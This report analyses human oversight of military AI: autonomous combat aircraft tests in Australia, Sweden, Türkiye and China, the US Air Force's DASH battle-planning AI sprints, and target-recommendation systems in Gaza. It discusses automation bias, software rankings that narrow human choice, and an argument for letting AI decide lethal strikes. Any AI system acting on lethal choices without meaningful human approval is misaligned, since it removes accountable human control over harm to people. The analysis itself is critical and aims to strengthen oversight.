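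For oversight, the useful comparison is which jobs each country gave to software and which it left to people. Who fired first is a poor basis for ranking them, because a drone can shoot down a target with very little AI on board, and an AI agent can fly a jet well without ever using a real missile.

### Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat

Boeing's Australian division designed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat to fly with the crewed aircraft of the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes it as the first military aircraft designed in Australia in more than 50 years. On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. The RAAF led the test, with help from Boeing and the US Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*.

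In Boeing's (2025) account of the attack, the Ghost Bat took off separately from an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a large aircraft that carries a radar and a team of operators. A Wedgetail operator took "custodianship" of the drone, meaning responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the attack. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the drone and identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the tracking data. The Ghost Bat then moved into position, received authorisation from the Wedgetail and fired an AIM-120 missile. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, who heads the RAAF, also said the custodian authorised the shot, so a human was in the loop.

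By Boeing's own account, one crew found the target and another approved the attack, leaving the software to fly the drone, position it and handle the launch. Boeing advertises the test as a display of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the Ghost Bat could have found the target alone. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* adds that photographs from the trial don't show the infrared sensor that some other Ghost Bats carry, though the drone's nose may have held a radar.

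A drone that uses another aircraft's data can keep its own radar off, which makes it harder to detect. But any mistake in a shared track reaches everyone who relies on it. If the Super Hornet's crew mistook an airliner for a bomber, the Wedgetail operator might see it labelled as a bomber. The operator could check the track against the Wedgetail's radar, but radar is better at locating aircraft than identifying them. Delays add to the problem, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second moves half a kilometre in two seconds, which could be enough to confuse it with another aircraft in a crowded sky. A test against a single target on a closed range can't reveal errors of this kind.

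The drone needed only four human commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. Vasile's *Boeing Australia Details New Features for Ghost Bat* repeats the figure from coverage of the Singapore Airshow, where Boeing's programme director discussed the test. Such a low count suggests the operator didn't have to steer. It doesn't measure how well the operator checked the target, since approving an attack takes one command however long the operator studied the evidence. The count presumably also leaves out the Super Hornet crew's work.

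Having a Wedgetail operator control the drones may let one person direct more of them, because Wedgetail operators sit at consoles and, unlike a fighter pilot, don't have to fly. Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. Before the missile test, Boeing's Steve Parker told reporters that a Wedgetail had already controlled two real Ghost Bats and a virtual one together. He did not say how heavy the operators' workload was. The arrangement makes several drones depend on one large aircraft, which an enemy would try hard to jam or shoot down.

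Parker had announced in November that Boeing would attempt the shot in December. That makes the success more convincing, because a failure would have been hard to hide. But one shot is too few to show how reliable the system is.

In 2026 the Ghost Bat flew outside Australia for the first time. Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026) reports three flights at Point Mugu in California, which the company says help to demonstrate the aircraft's "export potential". A Ghost Bat then joined Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July. According to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*, it flew alongside F-35s, radar aircraft and electronic warfare jets. The exercise took place about five months before the American CCAs left for their first large exercise. Boeing's account of Valiant Shield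 gives as few figures as the US Air Force's accounts of its tests.

The US announcement of the exercise, DVIDS's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield* (2026), promises that a human will remain in the loop "for all critical decisions" but doesn't define a critical decision. The promise comes from the US Department of the Air Force, so it doesn't show what rules Australian crews would follow in a war.

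On 1 December 2026, Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* reported the aircraft's first attack on a ground target. Defense Daily's *In Recent Tests, MQ-28 Fires SDB, YFQ-42 Shoots AMRAAM* says the test took place at Point Mugu and that Boeing worked with the US Navy and the RAAF. The drone took off and flew to a release point by itself, keeping its distance from simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station then authorised the attack, and the drone released a small guided bomb at a designated target. Boeing calls the test a success, but UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time* notes that the company did not say when it took place or whether the bomb hit.

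The person who approved the bomb's release worked for the manufacturer, which is acceptable on a test range, where everyone already knows what the target is. In a war, the decision would presumably be made by a member of the armed forces who knows the aircraft less well and has to judge whether the target is lawful. The test therefore provides developmental evidence that the release works, but almost no evidence of how well the human check would work in operations.

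The Ghost Bat is still a test aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) announced about A$1.4 billion (US$929 million, according to Kadidal's *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*) to make it "a fully operational war fighting asset". The money covers six improved Block 2 aircraft and a Block 3 prototype. The RAAF already had eight early prototypes and had ordered at least three other Block 2 aircraft. Arthur's *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026) reports that the RAAF is on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028.

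The Block 3 MQ-28 will have internal weapons bays, a longer wingspan and more autonomy, according to Vasile. The missile in the 2025 test hung from an external pylon, so engineers will have to test releases from the bay separately. The flight record is also short, with Boeing counting more than 150 flights since 2021, according to AVweb's *MQ-28 Completes Stealth Testing*. Even if all of them ended safely, a loss rate of up to 2 percent per flight would remain plausible.

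### Sweden's Gripen E and Centaur

In Sweden, Saab and the German defence start-up Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur AI agent in Saab's Gripen E, a crewed fighter. Saab's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), says the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, which buys the country's military equipment, "fully sponsored" the project. *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025), an article reposted on an anonymous blog, describes the government as a co-funder. Either way, the state paid for at least part of the trial, which was run by two companies with a product to sell.

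Janes reports that Saab wants to add AI to the Gripen soon, without the usual years or decades of development, and to reduce the pilot's workload with software that engineers can change in days or weeks. According to the blog article, fitting Centaur took only six months because the Gripen's design separates hardware from software, which makes it easier to add another company's program.

Of the four countries' systems, Centaur is the clearest case of machine learning. According to GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, Helsing trains it by reinforcement learning, the method that also produced the X-62A's agents. Before the flights, engineers had Centaur fight against itself in a Gripen simulator, a technique called self-play. The opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the agent always has a hard fight to learn from. But the agent may mainly learn to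 beat its own habits, and a human pilot who does something clumsy or strange can create a situation that never came up in training.

Helsing claims that this preparation was equivalent to 50 years of human pilot experience. That could mean 10,000 hours, if a pilot flies 200 hours a year, or about 438,000 hours, if the simulator ran through 50 years of uninterrupted flying. Either figure would measure how much the agent practised rather than how good it became.

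Centaur's three flights took place between 28 May and 3 June 2025, but accounts disagree about how much of the flying it did. Breaking Defense, citing Saab, describes three flight tests in which the agent took control of the Gripen E. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* says that the first two were "conducted via a simulator" and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. The accounts of the first two may differ only in wording, if the jet did fly but faced a simulated opponent. The disagreement about the third matters more, because if the pilot was moving the controls, the flight tested Centaur's tactics but not its ability to handle the jet.

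Accounts also differ on weapons. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that Centaur "issued fire commands" against another Gripen, while Breaking Defense says it cued the pilot to fire. The opponent in the third flight was an older, crewed Gripen D, so any shots were simulated. A pilot can refuse a cue, but the target in such a fight is too far away to see. The pilot would have to check the cue against much the same sensor readings the agent used, perhaps in a few seconds. Automation bias is a serious risk in those conditions, even though the pilot is formally in the loop.

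The third flight used sensor data to track the real Gripen D, ten months before an agent on the X-62A intercepted a real T-38. The Centaur team varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft. It also cut off the data that command and control systems normally send, which imitates part of the effect of jamming. Saab listed these conditions but not the number of fights or how Centaur did in each.

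Saab nevertheless called the combination of Gripen E and Centaur market-ready, but conceded that it needed more development and would suit only "mature" customers for now. Three flights are weak evidence of market readiness. The companies planned another series of flights for the rest of 2025.

### Türkiye's Kızılelma

Kızılelma is a jet-powered combat drone made by Baykar, which says it paid for the development itself. Baykar also makes the TB2, a slower armed drone widely used in Ukraine. One of Baykar's owners is Selçuk Bayraktar, President Erdoğan's son-in-law (Turkish Minute, *Turkey’s Kizilelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike*, 2025).

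On 19 November 2025, Baykar's Kızılelma locked its radar onto a Turkish Air Force F-16 and, according to the company's *Historic Trial for Bayraktar KIZILELMA* (2025), scored a "direct hit" in simulated fire. A simulated hit is a computer's estimate of where the missile would have gone, so its accuracy depends on how well the computer models the missile and the target's attempts to escape. On 29 November, the fifth prototype fired a real Gökdoğan missile off the Black Sea coast and hit a jet-powered target drone, according to Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*.

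The Turkish drone seems to have done more of the sensing than the Ghost Bat did. The War Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* found the first official statement unclear about whether the drone had used its radar or its infrared and video system. Baykar's *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025) credits the radar, made by the Turkish company Aselsan. If that is correct, the drone found its target with onboard equipment, and an enemy couldn't prevent that just by cutting its link to a fighter. Conventional software has locked radars onto aircraft and guided missiles towards them for decades, so the shot is not in itself evidence of machine learning.

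It is less clear who approved the shot than in Australia. Turkish Minute paraphrased Baykar as saying that the drone had used its missile "independently" against a target outside the operator's line of sight. That could mean the drone needed no other aircraft to find the target, or that no person gave the final order. The mention of an operator suggests the first reading, but doesn't establish that the operator had to consent. Baykar could settle the question by publishing the sequence of commands, as Boeing did for its missile test.

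Baykar and the Turkish defence ministry both announced that the Kizilelma combat drone had hit its test target, and five Turkish F-16s flew in formation with the drone, according to C4ISRNET's *Turkey’s Kizilelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (2025). The air force took part, but this was mainly a manufacturer's test of a prototype. All accounts of the test came from parties with a stake in its success. An outsider would want to know how many attempts came before the hit, though that doesn't make the hit itself doubtful.

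Competition to be first makes the publicity harder to interpret. Baykar claimed the first destruction of a jet-powered target by an uncrewed fighter with a missile fired from beyond visual range. Nine days later, Boeing claimed the first such engagement by an autonomous aircraft with an AIM-120, a narrower claim that the Turkish shot did not contradict. In February 2026 another Baykar drone, the Akıncı, shot down an aerial target with a munition made by Roketsan. Roketsan called this the first air-to-air interception by any armed drone, although, as Janes points out, Baykar had announced its own three months earlier. The two companies' claims can't both be right as stated, and neither shows how reliable the drones are.

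### China's GJ-11 and its training software

The main public evidence on China's drone wingmen is footage the Chinese air force released in November 2025 to mark its 76th anniversary. It shows a GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare jet. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) notes that the air force had previously shown the pairing only in graphics.

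Analysts read the film differently. Wei's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed* describes the drone as linked to the J-20, while Chen's *China Shows Off GJ-11 Flying With Crewed Fighters, Teases New Platform* refers more cautiously to growing integration "or potential teaming capability". Chen's wording is safer because a drone following a stored route, one steered from the ground and one flown by a learned agent could all look the same from a camera aircraft. The film also includes radio exchanges between the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026*, but an editor could have added those afterwards.

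Satellite pictures are better evidence because the Chinese air force didn't choose what they show. Three GJ-11s were visible at Shigatse, an airport in Tibet, between 6 August and 5 September 2025, and several were visible at Malan, a centre for drone testing. The War Zone's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* concludes that the aircraft had reached "at least a semi-operational state". On that evidence, the GJ-11 may be closer to ordinary service than the Ghost Bat, though the GJ-11's software is almost entirely secret.

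A 2022 computer animation showed a two-seat J-20 controlling three GJ-11 drones, which suggests how China might divide the work between crew and drones. The idea is sensible because a second crew member has far more time to manage drones than a pilot flying alone. But an animation is evidence of intent at most, and we can't tell from it whether the crew would approve each shot or only assign the drones a task.

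In its videos, the Chinese air force also describes a training network that connects real aircraft and simulators with AI-driven "digital forces", whose tactics change during mock fights, according to UAS Vision's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Appears on TV*. Such a network could help crews practise with drones without using flying hours. If anyone recorded the results, it would also provide useful data on when people accept or overrule a machine.

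An earlier report in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, described a simulator contest between an AI opponent and an experienced pilot, Fang Guoyu. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* recounts that Fang could beat the AI at first. The story is plausible, since an American agent easily beat a trained F-16 pilot in simulation in 2020. But it is a single anecdote from the armed forces' own newspaper, and outsiders can't judge how realistic the simulator was.

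The claims about Helsing's 50 years of experience and China's evolving digital forces deserve the same scepticism, because neither comes with a result that an outsider could check. But Saab gave the dates of its flights, the type of opponent and the conditions it varied, and Australia's air force chief explained in public who had authorised the missile. Journalists could compare those accounts and find gaps, whereas a promotional film gives them much less to compare. FlightGlobal's *Inside the PLA’s push for collaborative combat aircraft* argues that the real competition in China's programme is over software. Neither the film nor the satellites can show that software, so it would be unwise to assume either that it works or that it doesn't.

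### The four programmes compared

| | Australia: MQ-28 | Sweden: Gripen E with Centaur | Türkiye: Kızılelma | China: GJ-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Air force missile test, Boeing bomb test | Company trial with state funding | Manufacturer's test with air force support | Air force film, satellite pictures |
| Function automated | Flying and positioning for an attack | Combat manoeuvres, advice on when to fire | Tracking the target by radar, by Baykar's account | Unknown |
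| Human role before a shot | Wedgetail operator approved the missile, Boeing operator approved the bomb | Pilot received a cue to fire | Unclear | Unknown |
| Target | Real drone destroyed; ground target, result undisclosed | Simulated shots at a real, crewed Gripen D | Simulated shot at an F-16, then a real drone hit | Unknown |
| Published test data | One missile hit, order of events, number of commands | Conditions varied, no scores | One missile hit | None on software |
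| Stated national policy on releasing weapons | Not in the 2025 funding announcement | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The last row covers only what officials have said about these aircraft, and any of the four countries may have a wider policy on autonomous weapons.

Centaur had the hardest opponent in one respect, because a pilot in a Gripen D can notice what an agent is doing and change tactics, whereas a target drone may only fly a planned course. The Australian and Turkish tests show that a drone can launch a missile that destroys a real target, but not that it could defeat a crew trying to survive. The Swedish test came closer to such a fight but involved no real weapon.

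### Foreign interest in the Ghost Bat

According to The War Zone, Boeing has named the US Navy and Poland as possible customers for the Ghost Bat, which is relatively free of American export restrictions. In February 2026, after talks in London, Conroy said Australia was exploring whether the drone could carry British weapons (Kadidal, *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat*).

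A British missile would make the aircraft less dependent on American supplies, but engineers would have to repeat much of the testing that preceded the shot at Woomera. A foreign buyer should also ask Boeing for its records of failed and abandoned attempts, which would be more useful than more footage of successful launches.

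## AI that proposes battle plans

Before an aircraft can attack, someone has to decide which one should go, with which weapon and when. In the US Air Force, officers called air battle managers do much of this work, directing aircraft from a screen. If a mobile missile launcher appears 200 kilometres inside enemy territory, the battle manager must find an aircraft with enough fuel and a suitable weapon, and arrange a tanker and an escort, before the launcher drives away. A computer can search the possible combinations far faster than a person, so the Air Force is testing software that proposes courses of action and leaves the choice to a human.

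The main tests are the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which the service runs in Las Vegas. In each two-week round, companies and a team of military programmers write small tools for part of the battle manager's job, while operators try and criticise them. The organisers then compare how crews handle simulated problems with and without the tools.

### The rounds so far

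In the first round, in April 2025, crews had to work out what a commander could do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force's public affairs staff in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that crews decided seven times faster with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans alone, with errors "on par with human error". Crews worked on similar scenarios first without the tools and then with them, so practice may explain some of the gain, but hardly a seven-fold increase in speed. The organisers could have measured the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the tools.

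The second round, in July, was about choosing a weapon for a known target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced options in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many as human crews and was about as accurate. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, was less positive in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the humans took 16 minutes to produce three, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared seeker without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target. Breaking Defense describes such errors as subtle rather than blatant, which makes them harder for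 a hurried officer to catch.

The third round, in September 2025, required whole plans. A bomber may have several routes to a target, each needing different tankers, jamming and reconnaissance. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that software built such plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. Humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

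In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a round called MASH. One tool proposed actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support each pairing needed. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Because it was the same team, practice may have helped here too.

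| Round | Task for the software | Participants | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Propose actions | Four companies, one military team; US and Canadian operators | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | Six companies, one military team; US operators | 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with humans |
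| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build whole plans | Six companies, one military team; US, Canadian and British operators | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% viable for the best system, 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies, one military team; Air Force and Space Force operators | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No scores published |

Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said that early trends from MASH matched previous successes but that data analysis was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The quality scores matter more for MASH than for the earlier rounds because each tool in MASH builds on the one before. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time.

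The Air Force announced another result on 8 September 2026, but it may not come from a new round. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes it as a new round, while a Turkish newspaper report, Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, says it was MASH. A photograph with the announcement is dated 13 May, when MASH was under way. The announcement gives no scores for speed or quality.

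### Who decided what was viable?

The Air Force has not published who scored the plans in the third round or what "viable" meant. The word might mean that a plan stays within the simulation's fuel, range and timing limits. Software that reads those limits directly has a large advantage on such a test, and a human plan can fail because someone misjudged a tanker's arrival by a few minutes. "Viable" might instead mean that an experienced officer would be willing to fly the plan. In that case the judges should not know which plans came from a machine, and the Air Force has not said whether they knew.

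The human score is suspiciously low, because two months earlier the software had been about as accurate as the crews, and now it did twice as well. Perhaps the tools improved a great deal, or building a whole plan is much harder for people than choosing a weapon, or the scoring changed. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Ohlund himself warned that the comparison had many caveats.

The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several systems, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance. Picking the top scorer after the test can overstate how reliable it is. In a hypothetical test of seven systems that each produce viable plans 85 percent of the time, with 20 plans scored from each, the top score would average about 95 percent through luck alone. The Air Force could remove the doubt by publishing every team's score and the number of plans behind it.

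First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her remark suggests that operators were editing drafts as well as choosing among finished plans. It is consistent with the 97 percent figure, because a workable plan can still need improving, and she may have used a weaker tool.

The scenarios resembled war in some respects. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that veteran operators designed the most recently announced scenarios, which included real-world geography, logistics and mid-run changes to the rules for opening fire. The enemy and the weather are harder to reproduce. In the third round the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people had to announce effects such as a closed airfield. The round is therefore weak evidence of whether developers had fixed the fault with infrared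 weapons and cloud. The unclassified setting lets more companies and allies take part, but it presumably kept out the best data on enemy defences.

Ohlund now wants "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more like war, but viability would be harder to score because experienced judges will disagree about whether a risky plan is acceptable. The Air Force would then need several judges for each plan and should publish how often they agree.

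### Three hundred plans for each problem

In the second round, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent an hour reading one company's plans would have about 0.6 seconds for each, or about 0.3 seconds if reading both companies' plans.

The other figures from that round are inconsistent about how much the software outproduced people. Ten plans against three is about three times as many, but the Department of War's figure is 30 times. At three plans every 16 minutes, a human crew would produce about 11 an hour, so 6,000 is more than 500 times as many. The figures may count different things, for example whole plans in one case and every pairing of weapon and target in another. Oversight is a problem in any case, because even at 30 plans per problem an officer would have only six seconds to review each.

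An hour divided among 20 problems leaves three minutes per problem. An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand a plan can read six of the 300 in that time. The software's ranking determines which six, so it eliminates 98 percent of the options before the officer chooses.

Ranking plans requires a rule for trading one advantage against another. A simple rule scores each plan by its percentage chance of success minus a penalty for each minute it takes. A nearby fighter can reach the launcher in 12 minutes and has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. A bomber with better missiles needs 40 minutes but has a 90 percent chance.

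| Penalty per minute | Fighter's score | Bomber's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 68 | 50 | Fighter |
| 0.2 points | 77.6 | 82 | Bomber |

The ranking reverses when the penalty is about 0.36 points per minute. The right penalty depends on how soon the launcher is likely to move, which a commander may know but a programmer in Las Vegas can't. The rule also leaves out danger to the crew and to civilians unless someone adds it, and an officer who sees only the finished list can't tell that it is missing.

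Near-duplicate plans make this worse. Dozens of the 300 plans may send the same fighter along the same route with a different tanker, and if that fighter scores well, the top six plans may all be versions of the same attack. An officer who approves one of them is still in the loop, but has only chosen which tanker to use.

In MASH, the ranking came midway through the process. The third tool added support to each pairing in ranked order, so a good option near the bottom of the list might not become a full plan in time. Ohlund wants battle managers to present "the highest quality menu of decisions" to the commander with the authority to act. The commander would then choose from options a battle manager had selected from the software's highest-ranked ones.

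Ohlund makes a good case for generating many plans anyway, arguing that software can explore a large number of options and keep them open as the situation develops. If the tanker turns back, the 40th plan may become the best one, and the software can find it in seconds. Unaided crews don't examine hundreds of options either. Six good machine plans may well be better than three hurried human ones, provided the officer can find out how the software picked them.

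### Checking the plans

A constraint check is a fixed rule that rejects any plan that breaks a known limit. In General Claude's example, the rule would reject an infrared weapon whenever cloud lies between it and the target. Such rules are easy to write and test. The best evidence for them comes from the second round. The Department of War reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The department doesn't describe the adjustment, which may not have been a constraint check, and "would have" suggests that nobody reran the test.

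If 210 of 300 plans (70 percent) are valid, a check that removes 70 of the 90 invalid ones raises the valid share to 91 percent. That still leaves 230 plans, too many for an officer to read. The check should also use a weather forecast separate from the planner's where one exists, or it may repeat the planner's mistake.

Software can also list the assumptions behind a plan, such as clear skies over the target or a tanker in place by 14:10. An officer who hears that the tanker has turned back can then reject the plan without working through the rest of it.

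Shannon Pallone, who oversees the purchase of battle management systems for the Space Force, said in the Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026) that she had to remove automation from one system because battle managers didn't understand how it reached its answers. She said the automation could go back in once they could explain to their superiors what had gone into a recommendation. Her account suggests that people are more willing to use software they can explain, but not that they catch more of its mistakes. A fluent explanation could also make a bad plan easier to accept. A list of checkable facts is safer than a paragraph of reasons because the officer can compare each fact with information from outside the software.

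Forced comparison makes the officer do some of the thinking before seeing which plan the software ranks first. The officer might see three plans that differ in substance, in random order, and have to give a reason for choosing one. Or the officer might sketch a plan first and then see where the software's plan differs. This should reduce automation bias, but the Air Force's published accounts of DASH don't report a test of it. It also takes time, so it would suit a strike planned for tomorrow better than one on a launcher that is about to move.

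The Air Force could test all of these methods by planting flawed plans near the top of the list, then recording how many of them operators catch with each method and how long it takes. DASH already has the operators, the scenarios and researchers who study human performance, so the extra cost should be small.

### Wargames against an AI enemy

A plan that meets every fuel and weather limit can still fail because the enemy does something unexpected. Planners traditionally test for this with a wargame, in which one team plays the friendly side ("blue"), another plays the enemy ("red"), and each responds to the other's moves.

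The Air Force wants AI to play both sides in wargames. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and can play against each other, against people or alongside them. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the tools it uses to explore courses of action for blue (friendly) forces "apply equally well" to red (enemy) forces. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, also reports that Niewood admitted the service doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face. He hopes that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

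AI players would let the Air Force replay a game hundreds of times, whereas a human wargame occupies many people for days and may happen only once. But using the same tools for both sides is risky. If one program writes the blue plan and also plays red, both sides reason alike and may overlook the same weaknesses in the plan. Sweden's Centaur agent had a similar problem when it trained against itself. Winning 95 of 100 games against one red persona is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because those games don't test the plan against other opponents.

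Niewood is aware that "adversaries may think differently than we do", and the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies on how adversaries might use AI. A persona of a Chinese commander is hard to check because China hasn't fought a major war recently, which leaves few real decisions to compare it with. A persona built from published doctrine may follow that doctrine when the real commander would not. The Air Force should therefore use several red players built by different teams, including at least one group of people, and treat a plan that beats only one of them as unproven.

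### Will airmen trust it?

In 2026 much of the public debate was about whether airmen would use these systems at all. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports for Defense One that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. There is some basis for doubting that airmen will use them. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. According to a Pentagon official, fewer than 2 percent of the department's workforce used AI in their jobs in 2025.

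Some speakers treat trust mainly as willingness to act. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September panel where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, discussed defending bases against drone swarms. He wants operators to know that a directed-energy weapon will work, so that they can "push that button" with seconds to spare. He expects humans to be in the loop at first, and eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. He is right that hesitation can be fatal when drones arrive in large numbers. But his company benefits when operators use such weapons, and their willingness to fire doesn't show that firing is the right decision.

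Justified trust in the software means accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones. Suppose two officers each review 100 plans, 90 good and 10 bad.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Bad plans rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Plans accepted in total | 100 | 87 |

Officer B provides the oversight, but a survey of confidence, or a count of how often people follow the software, would rank Officer A higher. The Air Force's evidence so far is mostly about confidence. Henley reports that operators' trust in the software rose steadily during the third round, and quotes Nguyen, who began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools by using them. Her experience is better evidence than a vendor's claims, but two weeks beside the developers is an unusual introduction to the software. The Air Force hasn't published how often operators accepted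 a bad plan.

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the AI-flown X-62A, has proposed a stricter standard. In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), he argues that the military should let AI make the decision once it is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", but only if testing gives good reason for confidence. He says the AI should be better than humans at their best. He would also use simulation to check whether operators' interventions had been necessary.

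That last idea is the most useful for the software in DASH, but testers should also count the times an operator ought to have stepped in and didn't, since automation bias shows up as missing interventions. Kendall's example of a soldier shooting at pop-up targets on a range is less helpful, because every target there has a known right answer and a battle plan often doesn't.

At the AFA panel, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, compared learning to trust AI to learning to trust a navigation app. Drivers ignore the app, get stuck in traffic and eventually start following it. But drivers make many trips and soon find out how each one ended. A battle manager may use the software in earnest for only a few weeks in a career, and won't learn how the 299 rejected plans would have turned out. Cropsey's practical advice is sounder, which is to introduce AI one small decision at a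 time so that a person can still tell whether an answer makes sense given the inputs. MASH instead joined three decisions together, so an officer who sees only the final plan can't tell which of the three tools caused an error.

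## Target recommendation in Israel's air campaign in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers used software to find buildings and people for the air force to attack. This is an earlier step than the one in the DASH experiments, where crews started with a target and worked out how to attack it. The campaign followed the Hamas-led assault of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. Israel killed about 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks, according to Gaza's health ministry. Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from anonymous officers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of it.

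### Four systems and the people who used them

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. The IDF (2024) says the system combines separate sets of data and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. Officers say a second tool, Lavender, scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, whereas the IDF calls it a database. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

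The fourth, Fire Factory, plans the raids. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) reports that the software takes targets the military has already approved, calculates munition loads, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An IDF official said that human operators vet and approve each target and raid plan, according to The Japan Times (2023). These reports predate the war, so they don't establish how many strikes in Gaza Fire Factory scheduled. A planning tool also depends on the target list it receives, so if the list contains the wrong house, the software will assign an aircraft and a bomb to that house.

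Intelligence officers worked with the first three systems, and the Israeli Air Force carried out the air strikes. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, describes a Targets Administrative Division of several hundred people, which the military created in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. The investigation's sources were seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including air force personnel. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the division generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year that the military had once found in Gaza.

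The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or nearly 430 a day. It had averaged about 136 a day in the 2021 war and at most 122 in the 2014 war. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December. The increase came partly from people's decisions about what could count as a target, not only from faster software. In the first five days, half the targets were what the IDF calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the IDF hit them to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

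### Six officers and a denial

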